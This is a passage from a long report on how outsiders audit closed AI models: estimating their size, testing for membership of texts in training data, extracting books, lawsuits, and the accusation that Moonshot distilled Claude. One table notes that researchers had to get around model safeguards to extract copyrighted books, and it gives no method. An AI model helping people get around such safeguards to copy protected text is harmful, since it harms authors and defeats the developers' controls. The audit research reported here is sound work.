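They also discovered that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them, is a decoder-only Transformer, meaning that each token takes account of earlier tokens but never later ones. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model reused stored results for prompts that began the same way but ended differently, which a Transformer can do only if it has this design.

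These findings are more reliable than the size estimates because each test compares a service with itself, so the hardware and the number of other users affect both sets of reply times in much the same way. Gu and colleagues also set the false positive rate at one in 100 million, so false alarms would be negligible even if caching were rare. For GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the audit found caches shared within an organisation but not between organisations, as the companies' documentation described.

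Failing to detect caching is weaker evidence than detecting it. The audit failed to detect caching at DeepSeek, which says that it caches prompts. The test also didn't help with estimating size. Among Llama models of different sizes at one provider, Gu and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and how easily they could detect the cache.

At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. A provider that also wanted to keep its architecture secret could switch off caching or delay the faster replies.

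### Size estimated from what a model remembers

More recent work needs only the text of a model's replies. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to have stored that fact in its parameters, and earlier research suggests that a parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge. Li therefore wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, later dropping 89 of them as faulty, and tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The results fit a simple line:

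**accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant**

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86 percent. Some estimates were far off, such as 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of 3.2 either way. The true uncertainty for the largest models is greater, because Li had only a few open models of around a trillion parameters or more to fit the line to.

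The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. A critique, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the scoring had inflated the results of small models and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li changed the scoring and removed or fixed faulty questions, and the estimate fell by half.

A five-point difference in accuracy doubles the estimated size, so the estimate depends heavily on how readily a model answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which on Li's line would make it less than one-twentieth the size. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the questions at one of the harder levels, compared with 15 percent for the older model. Li thinks most of the gap comes from refusals and treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.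 Letting a model reason before answering can also raise the estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points this way, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size, although its weights were the same.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. The method gives a model short fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and measures how often it predicts the next word correctly. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from how much a model can memorise. In a similar leave-one-out test, all 19 estimates for dense models (those that use every parameter on every token) were within a factor of 2 of the true size. For 16 sparse models, the method could give only lower bounds, which ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size.

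Both methods look fairly accurate on open models, so comparing them on closed ones is informative. Nikolić's dense-model estimate is the size a model would probably have if it used all its parameters on every token.

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: dense-model estimate | Li: central estimate | Li: 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
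| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 563 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |

The central estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18, and the two methods rank GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders by size. Both sets of estimates could be right if GPT-4.1 is very sparse, because Nikolić's figures would then be only lower bounds. Refusals may also have lowered Li's estimates for Claude. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without OpenAI's or Anthropic's own figures.

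*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) supports the idea that recall grows with model size, but also finds consistent differences between developers. Llama models recalled more than others of the same size, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. An estimate of a closed model's size therefore depends on which open models its training most resembled, much as an estimate of compute from benchmark scores does.

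Sparse models make it harder still to estimate training compute from recall. Li found that in these models recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, but training compute depends on the active number. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. An outsider who estimated its total correctly and knew the number of training tokens, but assumed the model was dense, would overestimate its training compute 18-fold. For the same reason, Li's interval for GPT-5, from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion total parameters, does little to narrow Epoch's estimate of its compute.

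### A signal that the provider controls

Researchers measured all of these errors on models whose developers were not trying to mislead them. Nikolić explicitly makes no claim that the method works against a developer who hides a model's size, for instance by making it forget famous books. A developer could do this without changing the hardware or the number of parameters.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much a developer could disguise a model's size, although the paper's aim was to make models rely on documents supplied by the user. A model with 1.7 billion parameters normally answered 34.7 percent of the questions in a recall test, but a version trained on text without identifying names answered 3.9 percent. An ordinary model with 135 million parameters answered 12.5 percent, so a recall test would have put the larger model trained without names at less than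 a twelfth of its true size. A general-purpose chatbot that knew so little would be hard to sell, but a developer could settle for a smaller reduction, or train the model to refuse more questions.

Outsiders also can't be sure which model they are testing. Providers may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or replace it without changing its name. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues that tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 didn't match those of the weights Meta had published. A closed model has no public weights to compare against, and a developer that has trained a very large model can keep it for internal use and sell access only to a smaller one.

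These methods are therefore poor at showing that a model is small, but they might be better at showing that a model is larger than its developer admits, because hiding knowledge is easier than faking it. If a developer said that a model had 20 billion parameters and Nikolić's method gave a lower bound of 400 billion, a regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation. The regulator would first have to rule out that the service was looking up answers in a database or on the web, which can make a small model appear to remember far more than it does.

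## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a particular text was used to train a model, and researchers have worked on tests for this for about a decade. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*: given a record and access to a model, decide whether the record was in the model's training data. This is called membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

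Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the training texts more probable, so the model should give a text from its training data a somewhat higher probability than a similar text that was never in the data. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens and classifies the text as training data if the average is above a cutoff.

Unfortunately, this score mostly measures how predictable the text is. Legal boilerplate is easy to predict and a modernist poem is hard, whether or not the model has trained on them. Most newer tests therefore try to correct for difficulty. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well and also has a low loss. Another, Min-K%, looks only at the least probable tokens. Reference-based tests use a second model, ideally one that has not trained on the text:

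**score = average log-probability under the tested model − average log-probability under the reference model**

If a text is merely easy, both models should predict it well and the difference should be small.

### How researchers grade the tests

Suppose a test gives four members the scores 9, 6, 5 and 3, and four non-members the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1. The usual measure of accuracy, AUC (area under the curve), is the share of member and non-member pairs in which the member scores higher. There are 16 pairs here, and the member scores higher in 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 of them:

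**12 ÷ 16 = 0.75**

Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC summarizes a test's performance across all possible cutoffs, but anyone who wants to accuse a developer has to choose one. With a cutoff of 8, this test flags no non-members but only one of the four members. A cutoff of 4.5 flags three of the four members but also one of the four non-members. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1 percent. A test can have a respectable AUC and still detect almost no members at that rate.

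### Results near chance, and the problem of dates

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with a test portion that the developers left out of training. The researchers took members (texts used in training) from the training portion and non-members from the test portion.

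No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code, where the best result was 0.72. On a sample from the whole Pile, the best result was 0.558. One reason is that Pythia trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others. In separate models trained on the same data several times, AUC rose steadily with the number of repetitions. Another is that non-members overlap with the training data. The average Wikipedia article in the test portion shared about a third of its seven-word sequences with the training data.

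Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7, but they had often used old articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members. Duan and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia, keeping the same models and members but replacing the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. The best test's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles mention newer people and events, so a test can tell the two groups apart without detecting whether a text was in the training data.

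WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses dates to separate texts that were in the training data (members) from texts that were not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that Das and colleagues built from simple word counts, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7 percent of WikiMIA's members at a 5 percent false positive rate, far more than the best test that researchers had proposed.

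Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training. A copy saved partway through has trained on the earlier data but not the later data, and shuffling makes the two sets alike. None of six published tests scored significantly above chance on these copies, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### A much more expensive test

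These results could mean either that the tests were poor or that training leaves little trace. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their test, LiRA, compares the tested model with many reference models, each trained on a random half of a large dataset. Roughly half of the reference models have therefore trained on any given text, so the researchers can measure how much training on it changes the loss.

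With 128 reference models, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models that had trained once on a typical amount of data for their size. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, was among the hardest to test, at 0.553. Repetition again made training data much easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten.

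Hayes and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. An outsider could not run LiRA on a frontier model, because that would require training a hundred or more models of similar size on data the developer has not disclosed.

### Tests that use only the model's replies

The tests so far need the probability of every token in a text, which most commercial services no longer provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's replies. The test gives the model the first half of a text and asks it to reconstruct the rest, usually 50 times. The score depends on how much of the real second half appears in the attempts as matching runs of words.

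This test worked about as well as tests that use probabilities, and much better than an earlier test that used only replies. But its best results on recent OpenAI models came from Wikipedia articles separated by date. The researchers also built a harder set from old and new versions of the same articles. The table shows the test's AUC alongside Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia result.

| Test and model | Texts separated by date | More closely matched texts |
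|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| N-gram coverage, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, most of the apparent success disappears. The older GPT-3.5 Instruct is an exception, although 0.64 is still a weak result. Even the harder set relies on the assumption that the old versions of the articles were in OpenAI's training data, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

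The date problem persists in newer work. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, tested GPT-5-Chat, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a method that samples one word at a time. They used Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from March to September 2025 as non-members. A high score on these texts is weak evidence that the method detects training data, because the score could reflect the difference in dates.

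### The best result of 2026

Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and full training procedure. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared texts from the training data with texts outside it, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For pretraining data alone, the best simple test, which uses compressed size, averaged only 0.59. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, which is more than the difference between guessing and the best average.

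In the more informative experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens, and inserted documents of their own. They sorted 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document of each pair to insert. The institute's original model provided the ideal comparison for a membership test, because it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

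Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 percent on average. The effect was real, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But it varied so much between documents that it rarely identified a single one. These are the results for documents that the model had seen only once:

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to test a collection |
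|---|---|---|
| None (best of several tests) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the test caught only 3.8 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. A refined score that allowed for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8 percent. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99 percent of the documents that the basic test flagged would be false alarms.

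Detection rates varied widely by type of document. With a separate cutoff for each source, the twin-based test caught 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. The rate for papers rose with repetition, to 14 percent after two exposures, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, though each of these figures comes from only about 100 pairs. A test is therefore much more likely to work on a text that appears all over the web than on an obscure one.

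Texts seen earlier in training also leave a weaker trace, because later training overwrites it. For documents inserted near the start of the stage, at most 21 percent of the initial effect remained at the end. Post-training left 89 percent of the average effect intact.

This experiment is probably the best evidence on how much trace a single exposure leaves, but it covers only one model, with a billion parameters. Data used in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, specialised datasets, is easier to detect because the datasets are small and models often train on them several times, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some promising results come only from fine-tuned models. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that slightly changes a model's weights and measures how its internal state shifts, but the researchers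 had themselves fine-tuned the models on the texts to be detected. Detecting texts in a developer's pretraining data is much harder for an outsider.

### Why a high score is not proof

Suppose a novelist tests a commercial model and the novel scores far above the cutoff. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this would not prove that the developer had used the novel, however good the test. The novelist would have to show that the false positive rate is low, where

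**false positive rate = chance of a "yes" if the developer had trained the model without the novel**

Measuring this directly would require training such models, but outsiders do not know the rest of the data or the exact procedure, and training even one frontier model would be far too expensive.

Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each. Texts from after the model's cutoff date cannot be in the training data if that date is accurate, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the official cutoff. Using later texts also brings back the date problem. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff mostly solves the date problem, but it works only for texts from that short period, and the developer might have collected the source in question a year earlier.

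Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still give a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles that use that name. Unlike an unreleased draft, a published text influences what other people write on the web. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from the same kinds of secondary material.

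When Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of scientific papers into a model's training data, papers the model had never seen also became more probable, by about 4 percent per token. The effect of including a particular paper was smaller, about 2 percent. Anyone who compared the models with and without the inserted papers, but didn't use matched non-members, could easily have wrongly concluded that the unseen papers were in the training data.

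Tests can also be wrong about near-copies. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag data that was not used in training but closely resembles data that was, and showed how an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error. When they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests flagged the altered text even less often than texts that had never been in the data.

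Even so, a high score could help a regulator decide which developer to question. Zhang and colleagues' argument is also weaker for a model with a fully public recipe, because outsiders can train a good reference model, as the OLMo 2 results show. But when a developer publishes its recipe and data, outsiders have little reason to run the test.

### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues describe ways to get a false positive rate that outsiders can actually calculate. One is for the author to plant a random marker before publishing. Suppose a newspaper draws one string at random from 1,000 candidates and hides it in the code of a web page. Later it ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability that a model gives them. If the published string is among the top ten, the false positive rate is at most:

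**10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 percent**

This works because, if a model was not trained on the published string, its ranking of the 1,000 strings cannot depend on which one the newspaper drew. The published string then has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the top ten. The newspaper does not need a reference model or any knowledge of the rest of the training data.

The string must be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it and it does not influence other web pages. The newspaper must have planted it before the developer collected the page, which rules out everything already published. Ranking the candidates requires the probability the model assigns to each, so the method suits models with released weights better than most commercial services. A developer that cleans odd strings out of its data would remove the planted string but keep the article.

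An author can also spread the marker through the text as a watermark. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the author's software slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this effect when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. But for a model like DeepSeek-V3, 5 percent would be 740 billion tokens, probably far more than any publisher's archive.

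The remaining method needs no preparation. In extraction, an outsider gets the model to reproduce a long passage of the text itself. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on the false positive rate:

**false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations**

Chance is not a believable explanation when a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage. If each of the next 50 tokens had only two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. The chance of getting the right one by luck in a million prompts would be about one in a billion. This is only a rough guide because real continuations are not equally likely, and it fails for predictable text such as a list of numbers.

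### Testing a whole collection

A publisher usually cares about an archive rather than a single article, and weak evidence adds up over many texts. Banaei and colleagues used the exact twin as reference and needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data, at a 5 percent false positive rate. Comparing the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990.

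These numbers look far better than those for single documents, but they depend on pairing each text in the training data with one that was equally likely to be included and was left out by a coin flip. A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its archive has no such pairs, because its unpublished drafts differ from its articles and its newer articles differ from its older ones. Adding more texts averages out random noise but not systematic differences between the suspected texts and the comparison texts, so a larger collection could make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

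A publisher could in principle create good comparison texts by writing articles in pairs and publishing one from each pair at random. This would be much the same as planting markers, but more expensive.

### What a tokenizer reveals about the mix of data

Outsiders can sometimes learn about the overall mix of training data without testing for any particular text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) does this using tokenizers, the rules that split text into tokens. Developers often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep its weights secret.

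A developer usually builds a tokenizer by splitting a sample of text into single bytes, merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeating this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order, so each one shows that no other pair was more common in the sample at that point. Hayase and colleagues measured how common the pairs are in English, in other languages and in code, then calculated which mixture best fits the recorded order.

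By analyzing the tokenizers, researchers estimated that about 60 percent of the text sample used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39 percent of the sample for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. OpenAI had published neither figure. The method estimates the shares of broad categories, such as languages, and cannot identify a particular book or newspaper. The sample may also differ from the data on which the developer trained the model. For example, Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending one from OpenAI, so part of it is evidence about OpenAI's data rather than Meta's.

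### Books recovered from models

Extraction has produced much stronger evidence about particular books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses models' public weights to calculate the exact probability that a model, given 50 tokens from a book, will produce the next 50 word for word. For this probability to reach 50 percent, the model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99 percent on average.

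By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The largest first-generation Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, had memorised only 4.4 percent. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far less of most other books, including just 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested this on commercial models, where the researchers could see only the replies. It measured how much of a book the models reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. The table gives the results for the same *Harry Potter* book.

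| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | Yes |

The first three results are very hard to explain unless the text of the book was in the training data in some form. That text could have come from a complete copy, from many long excerpts or, less plausibly, from the outputs of another model. The 4 percent result for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because the model eventually refused to continue, so the figure may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the figures are a poor guide to which model memorised more.

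*Harry Potter* is close to the best case for extraction because so many copies and quotations of it are online. The *Sandman Slim* result is probably more typical of what an ordinary novelist would find.

### What lawsuits uncovered

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other during a stage called discovery. This lets the people suing a developer see its data, though the public often can't. Two well-known cases show how this evidence differs from what outside tests can provide.

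In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, at least five million of them from Library Genesis, and had later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. He ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025.

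The case against Anthropic depended on how it had obtained the books, which no test of the model could have shown. A bought copy and a pirated copy of a novel contain the same words and would leave the same trace in the model. Even a perfect membership test would have shown only that Anthropic had trained on the books, which the judge found lawful.

Extraction played a bigger part in *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023. The newspaper's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating the model to produce it. The examples were good evidence that those articles had been in the training data, but they could not show how many other articles OpenAI had used or how often ordinary users received copied text.

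Discovery could address both questions. In late 2024, the newspaper's lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company had set up for them. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The case had not gone to trial by then.

Discovery also has limits. OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results of the newspaper's searches, and the lawyers had to redo part of the work. A plaintiff also needs enough evidence beforehand for the case to reach discovery. Extraction can provide some of that evidence, as it did for the newspaper.

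### Why no test can show that a text was absent

Recovering a long, distinctive passage from a model can show that the text was in its training data, but failing to recover it is very weak evidence that it was not. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had most confidently identified as training data, of which 713 were, and could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. Extracting the easiest one with a 90 percent chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

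Richard Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Meta, and the company did not dispute that it had used their books to train Llama. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing of his novel *Sandman Slim*, and an expert in the case could not get Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. An outsider relying on extraction alone might have concluded that Meta had not used the books.

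A low membership score is also weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Even with an exact twin for comparison, the basic test missed 96 percent of the documents that Banaei and colleagues had inserted. A developer that wanted to hide its use of a text could make detection harder by removing duplicates before training or by blocking replies that match protected works. To show that it had not used a book, a developer would have to let inspectors examine its training data, and they would still need a way to confirm that they had received all of it.

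## Kimi K3 and the claim that it was trained on another company's model

Developers can also train a model on text written by other AI models, as they do in distillation. Companies often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid competitors to distil Claude. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale to build Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand.

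Moonshot had announced K3 about a week earlier. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower cost. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the release caused US technology shares to fall, and that Washington threatened sanctions along with the accusation.

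### Anthropic's earlier accusations

The dispute goes back to February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and Claude's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access.

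Anthropic connected the accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence on MiniMax included timing. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of a further 28.8 million exchanges.

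### Fifteen days, or thirty-four

Moonshot first denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post, in response to rumours. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and owed its performance to original design work. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he cited, among other things, a new training algorithm that supposedly gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion. All of this could be true even if Moonshot had also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

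After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days belonged in the *Guinness World Records* (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

His dates are not quite right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. It had suspended the model for all users on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a White House adviser who hoped that Fable would go "back into general release", so the public had been able to use it before the suspension. K3 came out on 16 July, or early on 17 July in China, so Fable first became available at least 34 days before K3, although nobody outside Anthropic could openly use it for 19 of those days.

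Even 34 days is very short for pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot had almost certainly done most of K3's pretraining before it could have collected anything from Fable. Post-training, however, comes last and uses far less data, and MiniMax's quick switch in February suggests that a company with a working collection system could start collecting from a new model within a day. Xian's argument makes it implausible that Fable's outputs were the basis of K3, but Moonshot could still have added some of them near the end of training. The argument also doesn't apply to Anthropic's older models, which had been available for much longer.

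Outside researchers mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios had presented no evidence that Fable's outputs went into K3. Some experts called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Others, including the researcher Braden Hancock, doubted that distillation could explain K3's abilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Dean Ball had no reason to be generous to Moonshot, since he works for its competitor OpenAI and had attacked it for releasing K3's weights, but he also thought that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

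Anthropic sided with the government, and its policy chief Sarah Heck described covert distillation as theft and industrial espionage. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

### The September report

On 10 September, Anthropic published much more detailed allegations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted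 Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

The table compares the counts in Anthropic's February and September reports. The periods differ, so the figures are not a ranking.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
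| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the new allegations, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Its public denials therefore date from July, before Anthropic described the relaying or gave the larger count.

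The September report supports Kratsios less than it first appears to. Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns it detected after February were aimed at its Opus models, which are a step below Fable. The only distillation case it describes that involved Fable is Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on computer security, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up. Anthropic does not mention Fable in its account of Moonshot, and it does not name K3. Anthropic may have left something out, since it says it included only a sample of what it found. But it published this long report on distillation seven weeks after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and it did not repeat the claim.

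### What account logs can show

Only Anthropic and its partners can see the logs behind these counts. Logs are good evidence that somebody sent certain prompts and received certain replies, but proxy services make it harder to identify the company responsible. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic reports "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate, and outsiders cannot estimate one.

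The logs can also fail to link exchanges to the company that obtained them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic would have recorded those conversations as traffic from ordinary users.

It is harder to tell from logs what a company did with the replies. Some companies revealed this by also using Claude for the next step. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In such cases, the supplier's logs contain part of the developer's training records. Anthropic also says it believes Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's outputs. For Moonshot, it describes a system for turning exchanges into training data but does not explain how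 it knows that Moonshot trained on the result, or say which Kimi model was involved.

Nor do the counts show how much the data mattered. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would contain:

**23 million × 2,000 = 46 billion tokens**

That is only about 0.2 percent of the 20 trillion tokens in Huang's example, but developers use this kind of data in post-training, where a small amount can change a model a great deal. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures. Some of the 23 million exchanges may never have become training data. If Moonshot relayed customers' requests at the same rate for all three months, those requests would account for about 2.8 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them.

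Anthropic is also an interested party, because it competes with Moonshot and in February used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. That is a reason to want somebody else to examine the logs, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic invented them.

### Government intelligence and the chips in Thailand

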